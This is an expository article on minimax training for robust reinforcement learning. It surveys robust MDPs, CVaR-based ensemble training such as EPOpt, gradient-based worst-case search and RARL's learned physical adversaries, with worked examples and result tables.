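# Minimax training for robust reinforcement learning: learned adversaries, action-robust policies and Langevin sampling

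## The worst-case training problem and its origins

Robust reinforcement learning trains decision-making programs to keep working when conditions differ from those of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, but no simulator matches reality exactly. The real floor may have more friction, for example, or the real robot may weigh more. Robust methods fix a set of possible disturbances in advance and train for the best result under the worst of them. This puts one optimisation problem inside another, and most of the difficulty lies in the inner one, finding the worst disturbance. Control engineers and operations researchers had each worked on this nested problem before neural networks were applied to it, and later methods draw on both fields.

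### The nested problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At step t the system is in a state sₜ, the decision-maker picks an action aₜ, and a reward rₜ follows. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution P(· | sₜ, aₜ) that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions that gives each action a probability in each state. It is deterministic if, in every state, one action has probability 1. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward.

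If the states are few and P is known, dynamic programming finds the best policy. It rests on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

A walking robot has far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network with parameters θ computes the policy instead, and training adjusts θ by the policy gradient:

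∇J(θ) = E( Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ).

Here J(θ) is the expected return, π is the policy, and Gₜ is the discounted return from step t on. Following this gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that came after it. The formula does not contain the transition probabilities, so recorded trajectories are enough to estimate it. Robust training often uses three optimisers built on similar gradients. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) looks for the step that most improves the estimated return while keeping the new policy statistically close to the old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits policy changes with less computation, by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities in its objective. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a deterministic policy for continuous actions by following the gradient of a second network that estimates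 the value of actions, and it reuses stored experience.

Robust training adds a second set of parameters, ω, for whatever disturbs the task. It may be the friction of the floor, or the weights of another network that chooses pushes as the task goes on. The policy under training is the protagonist and the source of disturbance is the adversary. With J(θ, ω) for the expected return when the two meet, the objective is

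max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω).

In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort robust methods by what the minimiser controls: the agent's observations, its actions, the transitions or the rewards. All of these methods use the max-min form.

The inner problem is to find the ω that minimizes J for a fixed θ. The minimum is the worst-case return of the protagonist with that θ. The outer problem is to choose the θ that maximizes this worst-case return. If the inner problem has a single solution ω(θ) and J is smooth, the outer gradient is the gradient of J in θ with ω held at ω(θ). With an exact inner solution, the outer problem is then more or less ordinary training. A search for ω that misses the worst disturbance overestimates the worst-case return, so the protagonist looks more robust than it is.

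### Model error as a disturbing force

Control engineers arrived at the max-min form because a controller designed on an imperfect model can destabilise the real machine through feedback. The model's error depends on the state, so when the error pushes the state further off, the error itself changes. H-infinity control treats the gap between model and machine as an outside disturbance w acting on the model. This disturbance is strongly correlated over time, so independent random noise represents it poorly, and engineers design the controller for the worst w instead.

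Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 that shares its title with their journal letter of 2005, carried this idea into reinforcement learning. Their starting point is the small-gain theorem. Let z be the error that the controller should keep small, and suppose that the controlled system amplifies disturbances into errors by a factor of at most κ. (They write γ for this factor, which here already stands for the discount.) The theorem then guarantees stability against every stable model error that turns z back into a disturbance with a factor below 1/κ. Finding such a controller amounts to a game over the quantity

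∫ ( |z|² − κ²|w|² ) dt,

which the controller makes small and the disturbance makes large. The second term charges the disturbance for its own size. If the controller can hold the integral at or below zero from a standing start, then errors never exceed κ² times the disturbance in squared size, which is the bound that the theorem needs.

For the learning version, Morimoto and Doya replaced the error with an ordinary reward r and added a bonus for withstanding disturbance, so the learner receives r + κ²|w|². A critic learns to estimate the value function, an actor learns to output the control, and a disturber learns to output the disturbance. The actor and disturber each add random exploration to their outputs. The critic's prediction error measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. When it was better, the actor shifts its parameters towards the exploration that preceded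 it, and the disturber shifts its parameters away from its own. If κ is too small, the game has no solution, because the penalty on the disturber for large disturbances is too weak for any controller to withstand them.

They tested the scheme on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and H-infinity theory gives the exact solution, the learned value function converged to that solution and the learned actor and disturber came close. That run began from a controller already known to be stable. A harder test was to swing the pendulum up from below. The robust learner and a standard one both learned to do this with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, though the robust learner needed more swings. When the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction to 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one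 failed. This result shows that the idea can work, but one simulated machine under one large change is little evidence of how often it does. The extra swings are consistent with a common criticism of H-infinity control. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, describe H-infinity controllers as provably robust but tending to be overly conservative, and study the resulting loss of performance in linear systems, where the worst disturbance has a closed form.

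Later work kept the idea of representing model error as a force. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which used a neural network as the disturber, notes that high friction at test time resembles extra forces at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. A designer who trains against forces need not list every physical parameter that could be wrong, but must assume that the disturber's forces cover the errors that will occur.

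### Uncertain transition probabilities

Operations researchers came to the same problem from statistics. In practice analysts estimate the transition probabilities of an MDP from data, the estimates contain errors, and the best policy for the estimated model can do badly in the true one. A robust MDP replaces the single P by an uncertainty set of candidates and judges each policy by its return under the worst of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model back to 1973, but the theory in general use dates from two papers published in 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and the journal version of a report by Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*. Both rest on a robust Bellman equation:

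V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

P(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions after action a in state s. The minimum is the only change from the ordinary equation, and repeated substitution still converges at rate γ.

The equation is valid only under a condition called rectangularity. In its basic form, this condition requires the uncertainty set to be a Cartesian product with one factor for each state-action pair, so that the worst-case choice at one pair does not restrict the choice at any other. The name comes from the rectangle, where the range of x does not depend on y. This independence splits the minimisation over whole transition models into many smaller ones, each over a single probability distribution, which dynamic programming can solve one at a time.

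The small problems are easy for natural choices of set. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short conference version of their work, use the phrase "inner problem" for them. One such set contains every distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate q, Σ p log(p/q), is at most some radius β. The divergence measures how far p has moved from q, and the data fix the radius for any desired level of confidence. Convex duality reduces the search over p to a search over one number λ > 0. Iyengar gives the formula for a vector v of next-state values:

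min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = max over λ of ( −λβ − λ log Σ q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) ).

A bisection search finds the best λ. For an infinite-horizon problem solved to accuracy ε, Nilim and El Ghaoui say robustness increases computation by a factor of order log(1/ε), which they describe as practically no extra computation. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, however, robust value iteration took just under twice as long as ordinary value iteration, in about the same number of iterations. At 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for the ordinary version. He called these results preliminary and the code unoptimised.

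In separate simulated problems, with uncertainty sets at the 95 per cent confidence level, Iyengar's robust policy gave up about 15 per cent of the return under the estimated model, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy.

Rectangularity can be a strange assumption, as Iyengar's standard illustration shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third whatever the proportion, but rectangularity lets the adversary pick a new proportion at each stage. The adversary can choose no blue balls at the first stage, so that "not green" has probability 1/3, and 60 blue balls at the second, so that red given "not green" has probability 30/90. The chance of red is then one ninth, which no single urn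 could produce, so a robust policy computed this way guards against a situation that cannot occur.

Without the rectangularity assumption, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent is rewarded only for visiting one state, and the transition probabilities into each state, as well as out of it, must sum to one. The condition on incoming probabilities ties the states together, so the adversary does best by sending the agent through every other state before it returns to the rewarded one. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether a network contains such a tour, which is a well-known hard problem. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that rectangular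 sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle in full generality. They also trace the main difficulty to the inner minimisation.

Grand-Clément shows that, under rectangularity, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP for the adversary when the protagonist's policy is fixed. This MDP has the same states as the original, its actions are transition distributions, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Any method for solving MDPs, including reinforcement learning, can therefore be used to find the worst case.

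### Why the best answer may be a coin toss

Rectangularity also has a weaker form, in which the product runs over states only, so the transitions for different actions in one state may depend on each other. Under the stronger form, according to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), nature (the usual name for the adversary in this literature) in effect sees the action before choosing the transition probabilities, whereas under the weaker form it must choose them before seeing the action.

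A small example from Grand-Clément shows the difference. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the system returns to the start. The adversary decides which action leads to the good state. If it can respond to the agent's action, it always sends the agent to the bad state, and the agent gets no reward. If it must commit beforehand, a deterministic policy still gets no reward in the worst case, because the adversary can make the policy's chosen action lead to the bad state. An agent that chooses between the actions with equal probability reaches the good state half the time against this adversary, whichever action it makes the good one.

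This game has the same structure as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The protagonist wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and it is pure if each strategy is a single definite choice. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because whichever player loses would have won by showing the other side. Let the protagonist show heads with probability x and the adversary with probability y. The protagonist's expected winnings are then (2x − 1)(2y − 1). If both probabilities are one half, the expected winnings are zero and neither player can change them alone. Two fair coin tosses are therefore a mixed equilibrium, in which the strategies are probability distributions over choices.

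Memory can help an agent when the adversary's choice is permanent. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent can randomise once, see where it ends up, and take the good action from then on. At γ = 0.9, this raises its guaranteed return from about 2.4 to about 4.3. If the adversary could choose again on every visit, the agent would have nothing to learn from earlier ones. Iyengar proved that, for policies without memory, a fixed adversary and a changeable one do equal damage, at least under the stronger form of rectangularity.

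The general setting for such contests is the zero-sum Markov game, a two-player MDP in which the next state and the reward depend on both actions, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Morimoto and Doya's disturber is the opponent in a continuous-time version, and nature is the opponent in a discrete-time version, the rectangular robust MDP. Under suitable conditions the game has a value, which is the same whether the maximiser or the minimiser commits first, provided that the player who commits first may randomise. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) present this result in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* and note that it can fail for deterministic policies. A neural policy can randomise over actions at each step, or a trainer can draw whole networks from a distribution, as later sampling methods do.

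### Following both gradients

Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not provide a way to reach it. The obvious procedure is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), which moves θ up the gradient of J and ω down it. Matching pennies shows how this can fail. With θ = 2x − 1 and ω = 2y − 1, the expected winnings are f(θ, ω) = θω, and the equilibrium is at (0, 0). Here θ and ω can take any real value, as network weights can.

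The gradient of f is ω in the θ direction and θ in the ω direction. With step size 0.1, simultaneous GDA from (1, 1) therefore goes to

θ = 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1,  ω = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

The squared distance from the solution has grown from 1² + 1² = 2 to 1.21 + 0.81 = 2.02. Each further step multiplies it by 1.01, so it reaches about 5.4 after a hundred steps. The distance grows because each update is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the solution, so it follows a tangent to a circle around the solution and lands outside that circle. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it, because the factor is 1 plus the square of the step size. If the players take turns, so that ω responds to the new θ, the pair circles the solution indefinitely without converging, and the squared distance stays between 2 and about 2.2.

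Extragradient repairs this with a look ahead. It first takes the GDA step as a trial, to (1.1, 0.9), and measures the gradient there. Then it goes back to (1, 1) and makes the real update with the gradient from the trial point:

θ = 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.09,  ω = 1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.89.

The squared distance falls to 1.1881 + 0.7921 = 1.9802. The trial point lies a little further round the circle, where the direction of motion has begun to turn, so the direction measured there points slightly inward. After a hundred updates the squared distance is about 0.74. Each update needs two gradient measurements, which is trivial for θω but means a second batch of trajectories when a simulator has to supply the gradient.

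### What neural networks add

The function θω is linear in each player's parameter when the other's is fixed. The return of a neural policy is in general neither concave in θ nor convex in ω, because changing the weights changes the actions, which change the states that come up later, and these effects compound along the trajectory. Gradient descent on ω can therefore settle on a disturbance that is worse than its neighbours when a much worse one exists elsewhere. The order in which the players commit may also matter, because the guarantee that it doesn't applies to the full set of randomised policies, not to the subset that a given network can represent. The classical alternative is to solve for the equilibrium of a small matrix game at each observed data point. Pinto and colleagues rejected it as prohibitive because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the action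 spaces.

The gradients are also noisy. Each is an average over a limited number of trajectories, and a disturbance that causes a rare but catastrophic fall may not show its effect in any of them. Noise also makes the estimated worst-case return too low when a trainer compares many candidate disturbances and takes the one with the lowest sampled return, because that disturbance will often be one that was unlucky in the sample.

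Minimax training also needs more data. The protagonist's policy gradient is correct only for trajectories generated by the current protagonist and the current adversary. Once the adversary changes, the same actions lead to different states and rewards, so the old trajectories no longer show how the protagonist would perform. The algorithm of Pinto and colleagues therefore collects a new batch for every update of either player. With ten protagonist updates and ten adversary updates in each round, it needs twice the simulation of ordinary training for the same number of protagonist updates, and a more thorough inner search increases the amount proportionally. Methods such as DDPG can reuse stored experience, but if the protagonist's critic ignores the adversary's action, part of what it learns from that experience reflects adversaries that training has already replaced.

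## Training on the worst simulated models, from 2016

A trainer can reduce the computation needed for the inner search by running the policy in many versions of the simulator and training on those where it does badly, instead of training an adversary. The disturbance ω is then a short list of physical constants, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, that stays fixed for a whole episode. A fixed disturbance is a weaker adversary than the one in a rectangular robust MDP, which can change the transition probabilities at every step.

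Domain randomisation, the most similar approach, trains on simulator settings drawn at random and aims for good average performance. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces its visual form to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Randomised dynamics followed, and by 2019 OpenAI was automatically widening the randomisation ranges as its policy improved. That policy controlled a real robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. But a policy can score well on average and still fail in a minority of simulators, for example by walking well in nine and falling over in the tenth.

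### Keeping only the bad trajectories

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, changed which trajectories the policy learns from. Their algorithm starts from a probability distribution over simulator settings and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N settings ω₁, …, ω_N from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator and record the N returns.
3. Find the ε-percentile of the returns, the value that separates the worst fraction ε from the rest.
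4. Update the policy with TRPO, using only the trajectories at or below that value.

The policy never observes the settings, so it has to cope with all of them by one rule. The quantity it improves is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases:

CVaR_ε = E( R | R ≤ q_ε ),

where R is the return and q_ε is its ε-quantile. If nine trajectories out of ten return 3,000 and one returns 500, the mean is 2,750 but the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 500.

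At ε = 1 the condition excludes nothing, and the objective is the average return that domain randomisation maximises. As ε approaches 0, CVaR approaches the lowest return the distribution can produce, so the objective approaches the max-min. For values in between, CVaR_ε is the lowest average return an adversary can cause by changing how often each case occurs, if it cannot multiply any case's probability by more than 1/ε. The adversary does this by giving the lowest returns as much weight as the limit allows, so sorting the returns solves the inner problem, at least for the sampled cases.

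The algorithm differs slightly from the stated objective. The objective ranks simulators by the policy's expected return in each, but the algorithm ranks single trajectories. A trajectory can land in the bottom tenth because its simulator was hard, or because the policy's random actions went badly in an easy one.

### The baseline and the warm-up

Training on the worst cases alone goes wrong in two ways unless the trainer takes precautions. The first concerns the gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula

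∇CVaR_ε = E( (R − q_ε) ∇ log p(τ; θ) | R ≤ q_ε ),

where p(τ; θ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy. An ordinary policy gradient allows any constant, called a baseline, to be subtracted from R, because ∇ log p averages to zero over all trajectories. It does not average to zero over the worst ones, so here the baseline has to be q_ε. Leaving it out can make the error arbitrarily large. It is easy to see why in a task where returns are positive: the update would then make the actions in the worst trajectories more likely. With q_ε subtracted, every weight is zero or negative.

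Rajeswaran and colleagues used a different baseline, a linear function of time-dependent features, fitted to the selected trajectories. When they switched from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 without a baseline, performance dropped very quickly.

The other precaution is to begin at ε = 1 and lower ε later. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that starting with a small ε made learning unstable, and suggested that penalising bad trajectories restricts the exploration needed to find good ones. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this failure "blindness to success" and proved that it can occur. In their maze example, an agent can take a longer safe route or a short route past a guard, who is present in 20 per cent of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. A standard CVaR method got stuck with 90 per cent of its trajectories reaching neither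 the guard nor the target, all with the same low return. At ε = 0.05, q_ε equals that return, so every selected trajectory has R − q_ε = 0 and the gradient vanishes. The rare trajectories that reach the target lie above q_ε, so the update excludes them.

If a fraction β of trajectories share the lowest return, and β is larger than ε, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most n·exp(−2N(β − ε)²). With 400 trajectories per update, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this bound is below one in ten million for a million updates. Greenberg and colleagues lower ε gradually from 1, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues switch after a fixed number of iterations.

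### Results on a simulated hopper

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran their main tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot earns reward for forward speed and for staying upright. They varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass, for example, followed a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Each iteration used 240 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps. They trained for 100 iterations at ε = 1 and another 100 at the chosen ε, then tested the finished policies on a grid of settings.

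| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, average settings | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

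Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 lowers the mean return by 5 per cent but raises the 10th percentile from 1354 to 2848, which is well worth the loss. Most of the gain in the mean over the single simulator comes from training on the ensemble, even without selecting bad trajectories. The 5th percentile at ε = 0.1 is only 1618, so the robot still does badly in part of the grid. Moving to ε = 0.05 barely improves the 5th percentile and lowers everything else in the table, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 trajectories.

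Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested an error absent from the training ensemble. They fixed the torso mass at 6 during training, varied only the other three constants, and then ran the policy with different masses. The policy trained at ε = 0.1 worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Robustness to some errors evidently carries over to others, at least when the errors, such as a heavier torso and a stickier floor, require similar caution.

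### Moving the ensemble towards the real system

A designer may centre the ensemble on the wrong place. EPOpt can correct this with data from the target system, by Bayes' rule. After one trajectory τ on the target, the probability of each setting becomes

P(ω | τ) ∝ P(ω) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, ω).

This formula raises the probability of settings under which the observed movements were likely. In practice, Rajeswaran and colleagues draw many candidate settings, weight each by the formula with a correction for how they drew it, and fit a new bell curve to the weighted candidates. They then retrain the policy on the new ensemble and run it once more on the target.

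In their test, mass and friction were unknown and the target lay far from the initial ensemble. After 5 target trajectories, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling. After 11 it was good, whereas TRPO trained from scratch on the target needed more than 20,000 to do as well. This comparison counts only experience on the target and leaves out the simulator training before each trial. The target was also a simulation, and the ensemble varied the same two unknown constants, so some setting of them matched the target exactly, which may not be true of a real robot.

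Later methods kept the loop but changed how they update the distribution. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt (2019), which adjusts the distribution until simulated and real trajectories match, and BayRn (2021), which adjusts it to raise the return measured on the real robot.

### The price of discarded trajectories

At ε = 0.1, each update uses about 24 of the 240 trajectories and discards the other 216. The 200 iterations used for the Hopper table required 48,000 trajectories, or up to 48 million simulator steps. In the second half of those iterations, the policy learned from about 2,400 of the 24,000 trajectories simulated. Greenberg and colleagues put the general loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/ε, which reaches 100 when training on the worst 1 per cent.

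They recover part of this loss by deliberately sampling hard cases. Their sampler shifts the distribution of conditions towards those that have produced low returns, and they weight the trajectories to correct for the shift. They proved that sampling directly from the worst fraction ε, if it were possible, would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most ε times its former value, which would cancel the loss. Sampling this way requires control over the conditions, which a simulator provides.

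Another remedy uses every trajectory. *Return Capping* (2025) replaces any return above a threshold y by y itself and then maximises the ordinary average. The reason it works is an identity for CVaR:

CVaR_ε = max over y of ( y − E(max(y − R, 0)) / ε ).

For a fixed y, only the average shortfall below y depends on the policy, and reducing that shortfall is the same as raising the average capped return. The method therefore has the same solution as CVaR training if the cap is the ε-quantile under the best policy, which training has to estimate because it isn't known in advance. Ten years after EPOpt, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses gradients of return quantiles to reduce the same waste and reports needing far fewer samples.

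### Searching for the worst settings

Random draws are also a poor way to find a rare bad setting, and the difficulty grows with the number of constants. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, search for it by gradient. Their algorithm, M2TD3, builds on TD3, a version of DDPG that trains two critics and trusts the lower estimate. The main change is that the critic Q(s, a, ω) takes the simulator settings as an input. The trainer stores ω with every transition and estimates

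J(θ, ω) ≈ average over stored states s of Q(s, π(s; θ), ω),

where π(s; θ) is the policy's action. Simultaneous GDA then moves θ up this estimate and ω down it. The inner step needs no new simulation, because the critic predicts how a change in friction would affect the return. Old experience also stays usable, since each transition carries the settings that produced it.

The estimate may have several low points in ω, and a single search can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each policy update it finds the candidate with the lowest estimated return, trains the policy against it, and moves only that candidate. If a candidate comes too close to another, or is the worst in no more than 5 per cent of updates, M2TD3 replaces it with a random one. New episodes use random settings for the first 100,000 steps and settings near the candidates after that,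 so that the critic learns about the whole set before it has to be accurate around the worst points.

The several low points do appear in experiments. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the worst friction coefficient moved between about 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. On a pendulum task with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. Without the rule that replaces candidates that are rarely worst, it was 541. These are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors of roughly 90 to 145, but the pattern suggests that a better inner search produces a more robust policy.

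Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain constants. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 tasks but the lower average return on 13. On one task with Ant, a four-legged robot, M2TD3 raised the worst-case return from 1,640 to 4,130, while the average fell from 6,320 to 5,440. Training took 2 to 5 million steps, compared with the 48 million allowed for EPOpt's Hopper runs, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

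Domain randomisation beat M2TD3 even on worst-case return in six tasks, including both tasks that Tanabe and colleagues had deliberately given a narrow range. On the narrower version of HalfCheetah, its worst-case return was 6,760, against 5,270 for M2TD3. A policy that solved the max-min problem exactly would have the highest possible worst-case return, so M2TD3 did not reach that solution. When returns vary little across the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is easier to optimise. On these tasks, M2TD3 loses more through imperfect optimisation than it gains from having the right objective.

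The M2TD3 paper also compared its method with one that trains against a stronger adversary, M3DDPG, which it adapted from multi-agent learning. M3DDPG assumes that the constants ω can change for the worse at every step, much as rectangularity does. This was more pessimistic than the tests required, because the constants stayed fixed within an episode. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG, for a fair comparison, had a better worst-case return than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks.

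### Reweighting a small ensemble

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, go back to an ensemble but replace EPOpt's cut-off with smooth weights. Their method, RAPO, keeps K simulators with different constants. It takes states and actions from recent experience, steps all K simulators from them, and uses the critic to compute the average value hₖ of the next states in simulator k. The weight of each simulator is then

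wₖ ∝ ρₖ · exp(−b·hₖ),

where ρₖ is its original weight. A bisection search chooses b so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between new and old weights equals a set budget. Take four equally likely simulators with values 10, 8, 6 and 2. At b = 0.2 their weights are about 10, 15, 23 and 51 per cent, whereas CVaR at ε = 0.25 would put everything on the last. RAPO thus keeps learning something from the easier cases.

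A second layer makes the value estimates pessimistic at every step. It computes the worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball with the formula Iyengar used in robust dynamic programming, which leaves one number to solve for. Solving for it at each state and action would be slow, so a network predicts it and a short bisection corrects the prediction to fit the budget. The error in the value grows only with the square of the error in the network's prediction. The policy trains with PPO on trajectories from the nominal simulator, and the pessimistic values affect it through the critic.

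The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which a simulated quadrotor carries a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads up to 0.25 kilograms and cables up to 0.5 metres. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random forces.

| Method | Error within training range (cm) | Error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12 |
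| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16 |
| RARL (learned adversary) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25 |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0 |

RAPO matches plain PPO within the training range and does much better outside it. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which favours PPO most. The crash rates are less certain, because Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, and no crashes in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14 per cent. Rates of 12 and 16 per cent cannot come from 20 episodes, unless they combine results from several policies. EPOpt does little better than domain randomisation here. Its error outside the training range is slightly smaller, but it crashes slightly more often.

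RAPO also does more computation per update than PPO because it steps every simulator in the ensemble, but a modest ensemble seems to be enough. On Ant, the normalised return rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16, and did not improve further with 32.

### Someone has to name the constants

All of these methods depend on a person's choice of which simulator constants to vary. EPOpt varied four constants on Hopper. M2TD3 varied at most three, each within an interval that Tanabe and colleagues set by hand, and their guarantee assumes that some ω in the set describes the real system. The formula for RAPO's pessimistic step covers every distribution near the nominal one, but in practice the step reweights next states sampled from the ensemble, so it cannot add an outcome that no simulator in the ensemble produces. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized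 LQR Synthesis* (2026) calls the choice of constants highly task dependent, so a choice that worked for one robot may not suit another.

Making the list very long or the ranges very wide also has drawbacks. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomisation helps when the real system lies within or near the trained variations but guarantees nothing beyond them, and a very wide range can make a policy overcautious even on the robot it was designed for. Checking a long list also takes a lot of computation. Tanabe and colleagues tested ten values of each constant in every combination, which required 1,000 simulators for three constants and would require ten billion for ten. Kim and Sreenath's tests on walking robots vary one constant at a time, which takes less computation but can miss a bad combination.

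Training on a list of very accurate simulators may still produce a policy that breaks a hard limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a small decision problem with a cap on accumulated cost, in which every simulator can be made as close to reality as one likes. Whichever mixture of simulators the trainer uses, the policy with the highest reward stays under the cap in the simulators but exceeds it in the real environment.

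## Alternating training against a learned adversary, from 2017

Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every constant that might differ between a simulator and the real world. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), instead trains a second neural network to push the robot while it works. This adversary learns by trial and error which pushes do the most harm. The designer no longer has to list the constants, but still has to decide where the adversary may push and how hard.

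### Taking turns

At each step both players observe the state and act simultaneously, the protagonist through the robot's motors and the adversary through outside forces. If the protagonist receives reward rₜ, the adversary receives −rₜ. Training starts from random parameters θ and ω and repeats two phases:

1. Hold ω fixed. Run both policies in the simulator to collect a batch of trajectories, give TRPO the states with the protagonist's actions and rewards, and update θ. Do this m times, with a new batch each time.
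2. Hold θ fixed. Collect new batches in the same way, give TRPO the adversary's actions and rewards instead, and update ω. Do this n times.

While one player is held fixed, it is part of the other player's environment, so each phase is ordinary reinforcement learning and TRPO needs no modification. But the adversary gets only n updates from its previous policy in each phase, so the protagonist trains against an approximate solution to the inner problem. Pinto and colleagues do not prove that the alternation converges. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trace the alternation to fictitious play, a heuristic from game theory that often works in practice but is not guaranteed to converge.

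Pinto and colleagues train the adversary, although random pushes are easy to generate, because the possible pushes can outnumber the robot's own possible actions and random sampling would seldom find the harmful ones. If the adversary were fixed, the protagonist could learn to counter its particular pushes and no others.

In the pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the trained adversary chooses its push according to how the cart and pole are moving. When the cart stands still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under a vertical pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up more and may run off the end of its track. A push the other way would do less harm, since the cart could brake.

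### Forces in place of constants

Newton's second law shows how a push can stand in for a wrong mass. Suppose the simulated torso has mass M and the real one M + Δ. If a force F accelerates the real torso at a rate b, then F = (M + Δ)b, or

Mb = F − Δb.

The simulated torso therefore moves exactly like the real one if an extra force −Δb acts on it. The missing mass also has weight, so each missing kilogram is equivalent to a downward force of 9.8 newtons, plus 1 newton of resistance for every metre per second squared of acceleration. If the true friction coefficient is higher by Δ and a sliding foot presses on the floor with force N, an extra contact force of ΔN stands in for the higher friction.

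These forces vary with what the robot is doing, and an adversary that observes the state can learn to approximate them. It can also produce patterns that no constant parameter could, such as a torso that gets heavier each time the robot lands. Like the adversary in a rectangular robust MDP, it makes a new choice at every step. It chooses without seeing the protagonist's current action, which corresponds to the weaker form of rectangularity.

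The equivalence holds only if the adversary can apply force where the physical change would act. In the Hopper task it pushes the foot, and no force on the foot exactly reproduces the effect of a heavier torso. A policy trained this way that copes with a heavier torso is therefore generalising from one kind of disturbance to another.

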